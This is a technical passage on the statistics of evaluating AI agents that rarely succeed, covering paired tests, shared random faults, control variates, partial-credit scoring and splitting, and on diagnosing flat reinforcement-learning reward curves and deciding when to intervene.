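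A much better choice is to use tasks that the trusted version has already solved. With this Beta distribution, a task that the agent solved on its only attempt has an expected success rate of 1.1/6, or 18%, nine times the average. Five disagreements then take about 27 pairs, or 55 attempts. An operator with 20 past successes on different tasks has nearly enough, and can repeat some of them. Repeats cause no trouble here because the test only asks whether the two versions have the same success rate on each task. (These tasks complement the easy control tasks, since they're hard enough to exercise whatever the agent's rare successes depend on.)

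The trusted version has to run again too. Its old successes can't count in the comparison because they are the reason the operator chose those tasks. A suspect that is as good as the trusted version would still fail about 82% of those tasks, and someone who compared that with the old record of 100% would wrongly conclude that the suspect was much worse. The suspect may instead look better than it is if its training data included the earlier solutions.

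Even with pairing, it can be impractical to tell apart two versions that perform almost equally well. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes two models that disagreed on 241 questions in a commonsense benchmark, with one right on 121 of them and the other on 120. By the paper's formula, telling them apart would take about 2.4 million questions. In another comparison, an approximate version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 4.9% and the exact version gave 5.4%. With as few disagreements as the 2% agent produces, the operator should use the exact version.

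### Sharing the random events as well

Two versions can attempt the same task and still have different luck, for example if a search tool fails for only one of them. In a simulator, the operator can give both the same random events, a technique called common random numbers.

In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) tested this while training a small language model to handle customer requests in a simulated back office. Each tool call had a 25% chance of a fault, such as an error, an outage or outdated data. Sakib tied every random draw to a particular event, such as the second lookup of a given order, so two attempts met the same fault at that event even if they reached it at different times.

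To measure how much luck mattered, Sakib ran the model eight times under each of eight fault schedules on 16 tasks. The *luck share* is the part of the variance in reward that comes from differences between schedules:

luck share = variance between schedules / total variance

The luck share, meaning the fraction of the variance in reward that comes from the schedule, was 0.33 to 0.38 before training and 0.44 to 0.53 afterwards. When two attempts share a schedule, that part of the variance cancels out of the difference between their rewards. With a luck share of 0.5, a comparison on shared schedules therefore needs half as many attempts for the same precision.

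These figures don't show how much luck affects agents in general. Sakib chose the mixture of faults so that luck would matter, and an early version of the simulator had a luck share of only 0.03. An operator would have to measure the luck share for their own agent.

Sharing a schedule also makes it harder to estimate the average success rate, because the attempts succeed or fail together more often. Eight attempts on one schedule with a luck share of 0.35 give about as much information about that rate as 2.3 independent attempts, by the formula for repeated attempts at one task. The operator should share schedules within a comparison and draw new ones for the next.

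The training method compared eight attempts at the same task and reinforced the better ones. Sakib trained three models with shared schedules and three with independent ones. Under tool faults, the models with shared schedules finished with a 66.8% success rate, and the others with 61.8%. Shared schedules did better in all three pairs, but the margin ranged from 1 to 10 points. They did not meet the criterion Sakib had set in advance for faster learning over the whole run, because in one pair the model with shared schedules learned slightly more slowly. In a separate test where the grader wrongly failed 10% of correct attempts, models learned about equally fast with either design. These results are encouraging for shared schedules, but three pairs are too few to establish a reliable training benefit.

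The main drawback is that a shared fault can give every attempt the same result. Between 52% and 54% of the groups with shared schedules had eight identical rewards, which left the learner nothing to compare, against about 13% of the independent groups. But some of the lost differences would have been misleading. When all eight attempts were correct, rewards still differed in 56% of groups if the grader's errors were independent, and in none if the errors were shared. Training on those differences penalized correct work.

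Sakib also built a simple two-choice problem in which sharing the grader's errors lowered the variance of reward differences by 9% but more than doubled the variance of the learning signal. In this problem, a shared error erases a whole group's signal at once, which outweighs the benefit of cleaner comparisons. A training team therefore can't assume that better comparisons between attempts will produce better training.

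Outside a simulator, an operator can rarely control everything, so fixing the tasks and settings still leaves some luck in each paired comparison. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score varied between runs with a standard deviation above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model is meant to always choose its most likely next word.

### Subtracting known luck

An operator who can't repeat the same luck may still be able to correct for it. Suppose a card player gets a good or a bad card with equal probability, and an analyst estimates beforehand that a good card is worth 7 chips and a bad one −7. After each hand, the analyst subtracts the card's estimated value from the result.

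| Card | Estimated value | Average result | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +7 | +8 | +1 |
| Bad | −7 | −6 | +1 |

The correction doesn't change the player's average win of 1 chip per hand, because the estimated values average zero. But the corrected results no longer vary with the cards. If the results for each card have a standard deviation of 3 chips, the correction cuts the variance from 58 to 9, and the analyst needs about a sixth as many hands.

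The estimates don't have to be accurate. If the analyst had used +3 and −3, the corrected average would still be 1, although the variance would be 25. But the analyst must know the probability of each card. If good cards actually came 60% of the time, the estimated values would no longer average zero, and the correction would make the player look worse by 1.4 chips a hand.

Statisticians call the card's estimated value a *control variate*. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the general formula:

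corrected result = result − c × (control − average of the control)

With the best choice of c, the variance falls to 1 − r² times its original value, where r is the correlation between the result and the control. The control's average can come from known rules or repeated sampling. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) uses this method to evaluate mathematical reasoning, with extra answers from the models themselves as the control.

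The formula also explains why the 2% agent gains so little. Suppose only a quarter of its attempts avoid a tool fault, and every success comes from those. The agent then succeeds on 8% of its fault-free attempts. Even though a fault always prevents success in this example, r² is only 0.06, so correcting for faults lowers the variance by 6%. The correction can't remove the uncertainty within the fault-free attempts, 92% of which still fail. A larger gain would require a model that predicts the rare successes from chance events, and a few dozen past successes are probably too few to train one.

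### What AV-AIVAT measured

Poker suits this method much better, since the probability of every card is known and the cards explain much of the result. The method is also needed more there. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match in which professionals beat a poker program over 80,000 hands and seven days by a margin that experts consider huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. The paper's method, also called AIVAT, corrects for the luck of the cards and the agent's own random choices, such as whether it happened to bluff, provided that the agent's probabilities are known. It cut the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten.

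AIVAT doesn't include a rule for when to stop an evaluation. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) combined it with confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the evaluator checks the results. They replayed 71,439 hands of two-player poker from 15 configurations of language-model agents. AIVAT's correction reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. Estimating the average winnings to within one big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand took a median of 74 times as many hands without the correction. Each hand cost $0.07 to $0.30 in computing, so the correction could save a lot of money.

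However, the 74-fold saving depends on an approximate confidence sequence that assumes the average behaves like a bell curve. A version with an exact guarantee needed only 1.37 times as many uncorrected hands. The exact version requires a cap B on the payoff, and the margin of error after t hands can't be smaller than

4B × ln(2/α) / t

where α is the permitted error rate. With a cap of 200 big blinds and a 5% error rate, reaching a margin of one big blind takes at least 2,950 hands, even if the correction removes all the luck. Li and colleagues also had no proof that the corrected payoffs stay under that cap, so even the 1.37 is only descriptive.

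The approximate version also exceeded its 5% error limit. When Li and colleagues resampled the data so that the true average was zero, it wrongly excluded zero in 12.4% of the corrected runs. The rate for corrected and uncorrected runs together was 7.1%, which implies less than 2% for the uncorrected ones. The 74-fold saving therefore comes from comparing runs with different error rates, and it would probably be smaller if the rates were equal. In a toy poker game where they could calculate the true average, the error rate stayed below 5% and the correction saved a factor of five to eight.

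The method assumes that the agent and its opponent stay the same. The evaluator must also know the probability of every event the correction covers, and decide whether to correct for an event before seeing its outcome. The evaluator must fix the estimated values for each hand before it begins, and can improve them during the evaluation only by using data from earlier hands.

Kim and Sandholm show that fitting the estimated values to the hands under evaluation can produce false results. When they tuned the values to minimize the variance over 10,000 hands between the poker program Pluribus and human professionals, all 14 players appeared to win about two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other tunings, they could make it look nearly certain that Pluribus had won, or that it had lost. The same kind of correction, used properly,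 had shown that Pluribus was the stronger player even though it finished the match with a loss.

### Counting partial progress

An operator who knows a task's milestones can track how often the agent reaches them, which happens more often than final success. Suppose a healthy agent succeeds on 2% of its attempts and reaches a working intermediate result on 40%, and a defect halves both rates. By the formula for comparing two versions, detecting the drop from 40% to 20% takes about 80 attempts on each version, while detecting the drop from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 on each.

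*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on robots. It compared a policy with broad prior training against one trained only for the task, using scoring rules written before the trials, with six to eight levels of partial credit. Its test is a betting game like those used for failure streaks, except that the bets are on which policy makes more progress. The table gives the number of trials of each policy before each test reached a decision. STEP, the earlier test for robot policies, uses only success or failure.

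| Task | Success or failure only | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Put fruit (simulated) | 40 | 10 |
| Separate fruit (simulated) | 77 | 18 |
| Dump vegetables (simulated) | 154 | 38 |
| Put container (simulated) | 169 | 33 |
| Turn object upside down (simulated) | no decision in 200 | no decision in 200 |
| Cut apple (real robot) | no decision in 50 | 29 |
| Clean litter (real robot) | no decision in 50 | 36 |

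Across the five simulated tasks, scoring partial credit required 598 trials, compared with 1,280 when scoring only success or failure and 2,000 under the original fixed plan. On five real-robot tasks, it required 286, compared with 376 and 500. An older betting method did about as well with the same partial-credit scores, so most of the saving came from the scores rather than the new test. Both methods assume that trials are independent and conditions stay the same. In *UserSWE*, a graded score also distinguished between the agents in 17 of the 55 pairs of coding agents, compared with five pairs when scoring only whether the agent resolved the task.

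The policy that makes more progress may not be the one that succeeds more often. Suppose an update raises the share of attempts that reach the last milestone from 40% to 60%, but lowers the share of those that go on to finish from 5% to 1%. The update would score better on a test of progress, even though it cut the success rate from 2% to 0.6%.

This gap between progress and success is common on long tasks. *RoboLab* (2026) tested a robot policy that succeeded on 13.5% of complex tasks but had an average progress score of 0.44, because even its failed attempts reached about a third of the milestones. In *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one policy got three quarters of the way through a block-sorting task on 40% of its attempts and another did so on 6%, but both almost never finished. On a microphone-handover task, several policies reached the three-quarter mark on more than 88% of attempts, but one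 finished only 44% of its attempts and another finished all of its attempts.

Giving an agent more time or computing can widen the gap between partial credit and finished tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, found that extra computing mostly increased partial credit. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), even runs that never solved their task kept gaining credit after the first hour. But in 65 runs, mostly on games and puzzles, later actions damaged work already done, leaving the final score clearly below an earlier one. It's safer to record the highest score, when the agent reached each milestone, and whether that milestone still held at the end.

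Partial credit works best for finding faults that act before a milestone. An agent with a broken submission tool can still reach every earlier milestone, so a normal progress score doesn't rule out a fault. The operator should still count final successes, and should choose the milestones before looking at the suspect agent's results.

### Estimating a rare success in stages

Milestones also let the operator split a rare success into more common steps. Suppose 40% of attempts reach the first milestone, 25% of those reach the second, and 20% of those finish. Then 2% of all attempts succeed. If the operator can save the state at each milestone and start new attempts from there, they can estimate each rate separately, a method called *multilevel splitting*.

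If the operator divides attempts equally among the three stages, they need about half as many as with full attempts to get the same precision, and the attempts at later stages are shorter. The reduction is larger when success is rarer. For a 0.1% success rate split into three stages of 10% each, the operator needs about one-twelfth as many attempts.

The product of the stage rates can be wrong even if each rate is right. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that the saved states may differ from those the agent reaches on its own, that attempts may share a hidden cause, and that an agent may skip a milestone or find another route. Averaging the stage rates over tasks before multiplying them causes a different error. Suppose a two-stage agent passes each stage 90% of the time on half its tasks and 10% of the time on the rest. Its true success rate is 41%, but multiplying the average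 stage rates gives 25%. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) recommends multiplying within each task before averaging, and recording the prediction before running any full attempts. If the full attempts then do worse than predicted, the agent may have a problem that appears only over a long run, such as losing track of earlier work.

### Estimating whether an attempt could still succeed

When a task has no obvious milestones, an operator with a simulator can restore a saved state from an attempt and run it forward several times. The share of these runs that succeed estimates the attempt's *recoverability* at that point. If recoverability falls to near zero much earlier in the suspect policy's attempts than in the trusted version's, the operator knows where to look for the fault.

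In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) did this with OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. OpenVLA succeeded on 51.6% of 500 simulated household tasks. They restored 838 moments from 51 failed attempts and ran four branches from most of them. They defined the *point of no return* as the first tested moment from which every later estimate of the chance of success was 10% or lower.

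Four branches give a very rough estimate. If one of the four succeeds, the estimate is 25%, but the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 70%. An estimate of 10% or lower means that none of the four succeeded, which happens 24% of the time even when the true chance is 30%. It would take around 70 branches per moment to narrow the interval to about 10 points either side of 25%. Rogers and colleagues therefore treat their results as support for qualitative conclusions, not as precise failure times.

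More branches wouldn't remove the other errors. Each branch gets only the time left in the original attempt, so a late one may fail because it runs out of time. With fewer than 100 steps left, 0.2% of branches succeeded, compared with 18% to 23% with about 200 left. The branches also chose actions with some randomness, while the original robot always took its most likely action. In one attempt the robot was stuck against the roof of a microwave, and random movements shook it free in some branches. In other attempts, they made it drop objects it would otherwise have held. The estimate therefore describes a slightly different policy from the one that failed.

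For the 2% agent, the method is useful only late in an attempt. At the start, a healthy agent's recoverability is 2% on average, so four branches all fail 92% of the time and the attempt already looks lost. The operator would do better to restore states from shortly before the end of past successes and see how often the suspect agent succeeds from there.

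## Telling a stalled training run from a slow one

Long failure streaks also occur while a model is still in training. Suppose a team trains the 2% agent further, and after 200 updates its average reward is still close to zero. The agent may be learning too slowly for the reward curve to show, it may have nothing to learn from, or the training may have damaged it. The curve can look the same in all three cases.

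### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Many teams train language models with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each update has four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts, often eight or 16, at each task in a batch.
2. A grader scores every attempt, usually 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
3. The software compares each score with the average for the same task.
4. It adjusts the model so that the actions in better-than-average attempts become more likely, and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely.

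The direction and strength of the adjustment depend on the attempt's advantage, which Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, write as

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the task has no effect on the update. (Eight successes have the same result.)

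If every attempt in every group fails throughout a run, the model doesn't change, apart from side effects from things like penalty terms. After a thousand updates, the run has sampled a thousand more batches from the same policy and made no hidden progress that might show up later.

But an all-fail group is often just bad luck. The table gives the chance of one for tasks with different success rates.

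| Attempts per group | Task solved 10% of the time | 2% of the time | 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 85% | 99% |
| 16 | 19% | 72% | 98% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 27% | 94% |
| 256 | almost 0% | 0.6% | 77% |

(Xiong and colleagues print 19% for the 10% task with eight attempts, which is the figure for 16.)

These figures are for single tasks. If the 2% agent's success rate varies across tasks according to the Beta distribution used earlier, 90% of its groups of eight fail completely. Larger groups help less, because many tasks have success rates close to zero. With 64 attempts per group, 76% of groups still fail completely, compared with 27% if every task had a 2% success rate.

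Xiong and colleagues call the missing signal a statistical artifact of taking too few samples. One small math model solved 26.5% of their problems on a single attempt, but 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts. This is good evidence that many all-fail groups come from solvable problems. However, their argument relies partly on teams having already removed the hardest problems, for example by keeping only those that a model solves in two to five of eight attempts. On a set of tasks where an agent succeeds 2% of the time, a larger share of the all-fail groups will come from tasks it cannot solve.

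### Trying the hard tasks again

The simplest response is to discard all-fail groups. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes how DAPO, a widely used training method, drops groups with identical rewards after the attempts finish and draws new tasks to fill the batch. Another method, GRESO, predicts from earlier passes through the data which tasks will produce such groups, and skips them. The model may then never get enough attempts at a task it rarely solves.

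Discarding groups also distorts the reward curve. Every group of eight that DAPO keeps contains at least one success, so the average reward in those groups can't fall below 12.5%, even if the model succeeds on only 0.1% of all its attempts.

Several recent methods give hard tasks more attempts. Xiong and colleagues tested two versions. One samples each task until it has enough successes. The other keeps a running estimate of each task's success rate p and allocates attempts in proportion to 1/√p, so a task with a 2% success rate gets five times as many attempts as one with a 50% success rate. Their approach reached a given performance up to twice as fast as standard training with the same total number of attempts.

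*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a method that samples in stages and stops at the first success. If the last stage also fails, the method inserts an earlier correct answer to the same task. This reuse can help only with tasks the model has solved before.

Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Mixed Groups*, point out that a plain success rate is 0% both for a task with no successes in eight attempts and for one with none in 80. Their method instead keeps a Beta distribution for each task. With a uniform prior, for example, the estimated success rates would be 10% and 1.2%. The method gives priority to tasks whose estimates are close to those of tasks that recently gave mixed results. On two math models it raised average accuracy by 3.4 and 2.9 points over standard training, and it used 29.6% fewer attempts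 than DAPO-style sampling.

Making a fresh set of attempts may not be the best way to retry an unsolved task. Sarch, Wu and colleagues (*Learning to Persist in Visual Search*, 2026) trained models to find small objects in large images. They tested Never Give Up, a method by Noukhovitch and colleagues that gives an unsolved task eight fresh attempts half the time. For a task with a 2% success rate, this raises the chance of at least one success from 15% to only 21%. Even so, models trained this way reached 59.4% accuracy on hard images, compared with 50.0% for standard training.

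Sarch and colleagues' own method reached 66.0%. It deletes the wrong answer and the reasoning behind it, keeps the record of where the model has already looked, and makes the model look somewhere else. Yang's work on coding agents suggested that failed attempts left in view can cause new errors, so deleting the faulty reasoning may be an important reason for this result.

More sampling does not always help, though. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes that no way of choosing tasks can create a learning signal on a task the model solves with probability zero. Learning from a first success is also unreliable. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that when a group contains only one success, the update reinforces only that attempt, including any irrelevant habits in it.

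### Two flat curves with different endings

Two experiments from autumn 2025 produced similar flat curves but ended differently. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small language model a star-shaped graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model earned a reward only for finding the complete correct path from the center to a given endpoint, which it never did.

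Prakash and Buvanesh tried a standard group-relative method and three methods designed to get more out of sparse rewards. VinePPO gives credit to individual steps, progress rewards do the same with the help of a second model, and best-of-N fine-tuning encourages varied answers. All four methods stayed at zero. To rule out a late breakthrough, they trained the two step-by-step methods about five times as long as the others. But each update with these two methods also took about five times as long, so if they measured training length in time, the two methods may have made no more updates than the others.

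VinePPO failed because it still depends on successes. It values a step by completing the attempt several times from before the step and several times from after it, then comparing the success rates. When every completion fails, both rates are zero and the step earns no credit. A non-zero learning signal doesn't guarantee progress either. Progress rewards could avoid the zero rates by using a helper model that solved the task 65% or 85% of the time. About half of the steps then earned or lost credit, but the trained model's success rate stayed at zero, and its outputs often turned into repeated characters or words.

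Prakash and Buvanesh then added an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes, and the standard method, unchanged, learned the hard task. Two other kinds of easy graph didn't help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. In both cases the average reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the tasks and none of the hard ones. A team that saw only the average might have thought the run was going well. Mixing all three kinds of easy graph with the hard one did work, so a team doesn't have to guess which kind will help.

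Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a model to write programs in a language based on Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots by the colored tape they carry. On one family of puzzles, the model solved none in 128 attempts each, and rewarding only complete solutions produced no progress. They then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 updates, when the model still produced almost no complete solutions. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates and then jumped to nearly 100%.

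The runs differed in whether the model ever produced a success. Each update in the Manufactoria run used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in total. A success rate of 0.5% would give about four successes per update. Even 0.01% would give about one every 13 updates, or about 35 over the whole plateau. These would be too rare to notice on a chart that runs from 0% to 100%, but each one gives training something to reinforce. In the graph experiment, the model had no successes until the easier graphs were introduced.

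Whether a success rate is effectively zero depends on the training budget. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts would take about 1,300 updates of this size to produce its first success, so a team planning 1,000 updates should treat that task much like an impossible one.

Partial rewards don't always lead to complete solutions. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the share of test cases passed rose a little, but the model never wrote a fully correct program. The choice of easier tasks also matters. Sun and colleagues tried two intermediate families of similar difficulty. Practice at matching patterns in the tape prepared the model for the original family, which also involves finding patterns, but practice at reading the tape as a number did not.

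Other work confirms that a few successes can be enough to start learning. In a simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), standard training reached 99.1% on easy problems and 0.0% on hard ones. A model given hints during training reached 99.5% on the hard problems when tested without them, having learned from an average of 7.4 guided successes per run. So few were enough because the same difficult decisions came up in many problems, which may not be true of real tasks. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports that direct training barely helped on problems with no success in 64 attempts, but putting them in easier formats raised accuracy. Prakash and Buvanesh also found that training first on a stronger model's correct solutions helped.

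Notes published as *POPE Learning to Reason on Hard Problems via Privileged On Policy Exploration* (2026) give some evidence against adding easy problems. In one experiment, adding easy problems sped up early progress on a hard training set, but the model ended up solving fewer of the hard problems than when it was trained on those alone. That model could already solve some of the hard problems, while the graph model could solve none. Easy problems may therefore be most useful for getting a first success, and the team may need to reduce the share of easy problems later.

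### What determines the length of a plateau

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, developed a mathematical theory of these plateaus, which they released in February 2026 and revised in June. It describes a simplified setting:

- Each task is a chain of operations that the model must apply in order, and longer chains are harder.
- The model can already carry out any single operation almost perfectly. It only has to learn which one comes next, and it starts with no preference.
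- Only the final result earns a reward, and applying the operations in the wrong order almost never produces it.
- The model is a very small transformer (the type of network behind most language models), and the number of possible results, d, is very large.
- Training uses an equal mix of several chain lengths, each R times as long as the one before.

If the team trains only on long chains, the learning signal at the start is almost zero, and it shrinks exponentially as the chains get longer. With a mixture, the model learns the short chains first. Huang and colleagues then measure the plateau from the moment it solves one length 99% of the time to the moment it solves the next length 1% of the time. Their main theorems say that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of updates in this plateau is

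- proportional to (M/η) × d^(C − 1) when the jump in length R is very large
- at most (M/η) × d^(CR/(C + R) − 1) when R is moderate

Here M is the longest chain in the mixture, η is the learning rate, and C is a constant describing how strongly the model responds to the right operation. Once the success rate on the new length L reaches 1%, it climbs to 99% within about (M/η) × L updates.

The last factor in the plateau depends heavily on the size of the jump. With C = 4 and d = 100, it is 1,000,000 for a very large jump, 100 for R = 4 and about 5 for R = 2. The theory assumes larger values, so this example only illustrates the arithmetic.

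According to the theory, training on short chains keeps improving the model's choice of operations during the plateau, even after the model solves nearly all the short chains. The success rate on longer chains shows no visible change until this improvement is large enough, then rises quickly. So the model can be making progress while the curve is flat, but the curve doesn't show how much of the plateau remains.

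The theorems don't predict how many updates a real model will need, because they leave out constant factors and apply only in the limit of very large d. They also assume that difficulty depends only on length, while the graph and Manufactoria experiments show that the type of easy task matters too. But the basic prediction held when Huang and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. Progress was steady when the lengths were closely spaced, but when the gaps were wide, the success rate on longer numbers stayed flat for long periods and sometimes never rose.

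### Successes that lead nowhere

In Huang and colleagues' theory, the first rewards on long chains come from lucky guesses, which teach the model nothing useful. Something similar happens in real training. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, followed math problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. The model answered some of these problems correctly during training but still solved them less than 10% of the time at the end.

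| Model | Produced successes but never improved | Learned | No success during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30% | 26% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22% | 32% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17% | 14% | 47% |

(The rows don't add up to 100% because Chen and colleagues counted a problem as learned or not only if three separate training runs agreed.)

More successes didn't close the gap between the two kinds of problem. Chen and colleagues tried replaying old correct answers, making 64 attempts per problem and training directly on correct solutions from elsewhere. On the problems that never improved, the model often reached the right answer through incoherent or mistaken reasoning. In longer runs, the reward on some of them eventually jumped, but performance on separate test problems fell at the same time. A late jump in reward is therefore not always a real improvement, and it needs checking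 on tasks outside the training set.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for an early sign of success in failed answers. They measured how uncertain a model was about each next word, and compared the first fifth of each answer with the whole. The model tended to be more uncertain at the start of a failed answer when it would soon solve that problem for the first time. A team could use such a sign before there are any successes to count.

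The evidence for it is still thin. Zhu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 attempts succeeded. A problem with a constant 1% success rate would pass this test 47% of the time, so it would often switch between solved and unsolved without any learning. In one continuation of their training run, 120 problems became solved and 116 became unsolved. In another, about 118 became solved and about 103 became unsolved. They call the first continuation the better one, but its net gain was four problems, compared with about 15 for the other.

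### Runs that break down

A flat curve can also mean that training has destroyed an ability the model had. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, showed this in simulated auctions, where a bid above 5 won and a bid below 5 earned nothing. The best policy was to bid just above 5. The model started with bids around 10 and learned to lower them, but an update could easily push them too far. They gave each training run one of five labels:

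| Label | Reward curve |
|---|---|
| Early collapse | Improves briefly, then drops to near zero |
| Delayed collapse | Improves a lot, then drops to near zero |
| Failed to reach informative reward | Never gets going |
| Limited or low reward | Stays low |
| Sustained high | Rises and stays high |

A small overshoot was enough to remove the learning signal. At the start, the bids had a standard deviation of 0.5, and each round of training used 250 bids. With the same spread, an average bid of 4 would still win about six auctions per round, but an average of 3 would win one auction about every 126 rounds. From then on, the curve would look the same as if the run had never started learning. The team needs the earlier part of the curve or a saved copy of the earlier model to tell the two cases apart.

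Limiting the size of each update prevented the collapse in every run of the simplest training method, but it didn't always help when a second network estimated future rewards. Near one collapse, that network's estimates were so wrong that losing bids looked better than winning ones. The model was still updating, but in the wrong direction.

In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) found that the breakdowns came from updates that accumulated too much change in the model. They trained a small math model and defined failure in advance. A run failed when its accuracy fell below half its best value so far. If that never happened, it failed when the gradient's size (the overall strength of an update) rose above four times its early median and stayed high in at least three of the next eight batches.

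Without clipping, a common limit on how much each update can change the model, runs failed after 30,000 to 50,000 attempts. This took 648 updates with batches of 512 attempts, but only 56 to 80 with batches of 4,096. The number of attempts was therefore a better measure than the number of updates of how close a run was to failing. Li and colleagues raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so this may not hold otherwise. Clipping delayed failure by a factor of two for the small batches and four for the large ones, but didn't always prevent it. Two clipped runs with identical settings finished with accuracies of 22.9% and 4.8% because one broke down late.

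The accuracy rule would need a larger sample for a model that rarely succeeds. A model with a constant 2% success rate averages about ten successes in 512 test attempts. If its best test so far had 15 successes, seven or fewer would count as a failure under the rule, but a result that low happens by chance in about one test in five.

Gradient size is a useful but unreliable warning sign. It rose in some of Li and colleagues' failing runs, but in the simplest auction runs it fell to zero as the rewards disappeared. *Divergence*, which measures how far the model's choices have moved from a reference model's (usually the starting model's), has similar limits. In the graph experiment, a weak penalty on divergence let best-of-N training drift into long, repetitive answers. A stronger penalty kept training stable, but the model still didn't solve any problems.

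### What to do about a flat curve

Once the team has ruled out a faulty grader and outputs cut off by a length limit, it can search the training log for successes. After 400 updates of 768 attempts each, the log contains over 300,000 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.01% should have produced about 30 successes. Someone should read several of them to check that the reasoning is sound.

The log can't show the current success rate, because the model and the choice of tasks may have changed throughout the run. To measure it, the team should freeze the current model and test it on a large separate sample, then do the same with the starting model and the best saved version. A sample of 3,000 attempts takes about as much compute as four updates. Suppose the starting model succeeds three times and the current one 15 times. Both rates are below 1%, so the chart looks flat, but if the models were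 equally good, 18 successes would split at least this unevenly less than 1% of the time.

No successes in 3,000 attempts would put the success rate below about 0.1% by the rule of three. A rate just under that would still produce a success in about half of all updates, so the team should consider the log as well.

The next step is to check the gradient, the divergence and the length of the outputs. The table shows typical patterns, though none is conclusive.

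| | Nothing to learn from | Slow learning | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in the separate sample | None, now or at the start | Few, but more than at the start | Fewer than in an earlier version |
| Gradient from the reward | Zero | Small, with bursts after successes | May jump or fade away |
| Divergence from the starting model | Very little | Gradual increase | May grow quickly |
| Outputs | Much the same as at the start | Gradual changes | May become long and repetitive |
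| Easier versions of the task | No improvement | Improving | Getting worse |

If the run also includes easier tasks, the team should measure all of this separately for the hard ones, because learning on the easy tasks can make the gradients look healthy while the hard tasks contribute nothing.

Testing the model on easier versions of the task, such as shorter problems, multiple-choice versions or single parts of the full task, also shows the team what to change. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), a model that had failed every attempt at 98 hard math problems solved 78 of them at least once after seeing a simpler, related subproblem. The subproblems were based on the known solutions and gave away part of the answer, but the result still suggests that the model lacked one step in many of these problems rather than the whole skill. If the success rate drops from nearly 100% at one level of difficulty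 to zero at the next, the team should add tasks in between.

The team should decide in advance when to review the run and what result would justify continuing. It might take another sample of 3,000 after 100,000 more attempts, and continue only if successes have clearly increased or the model has started to solve the next level of difficulty. No formula gives the right interval. The Manufactoria plateau lasted about 350,000 attempts, so a team that looked only at the reward curve at 100,000 could have stopped a run that would later have succeeded.

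## Deciding when to intervene, and what acting too early costs

An operator can use a failure streak to estimate the probability that the agent is broken, but the right response also depends on how much harm each action would do if the agent is healthy. After 100 straight failures, an operator who started with a 5% prior puts the chance of a defect at 28%. That is ample reason to check the logs but far from enough to retrain the model, because retraining a healthy agent would do more harm than checking its logs unnecessarily.

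### The cost threshold

Let q be the probability of a defect. If the operator acts on a healthy agent, the action was unnecessary and its cost, F, is wasted. If the operator waits and the agent is broken, it goes on failing until the next review, at a cost M. (The cost of repairing a broken agent drops out of the comparison, because the operator has to pay it sooner or later anyway.) Acting has an expected loss of (1 − q) × F, and waiting has one of q × M, so acting is cheaper when

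q > F / (F + M)

It's convenient to measure M and F in attempts. If the next review is 100 attempts away and a broken agent wastes all of them, M is 100. A log check that uses the resources of ten attempts has F = 10, so it is worth doing once the probability of a defect passes 10/110, or about 9%. For retraining with F = 300, the probability must pass 75%.

To turn these thresholds into streaks, write the rule in odds. The odds of a defect must exceed F/M. With a 5% prior they start at 1 to 19, and L straight failures multiply them by 0.98^(−L) if the suspected defect makes success impossible:

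0.98^(−L) / 19 > F / M

Checking the log is justified once 0.98^(−L) exceeds 1.9, which takes 32 consecutive failures. Retraining is justified once it exceeds 57, which takes 201. A streak becomes "significant" at the 5% level after 149 failures, which is far too long to wait before reading a log but still too early to retrain.

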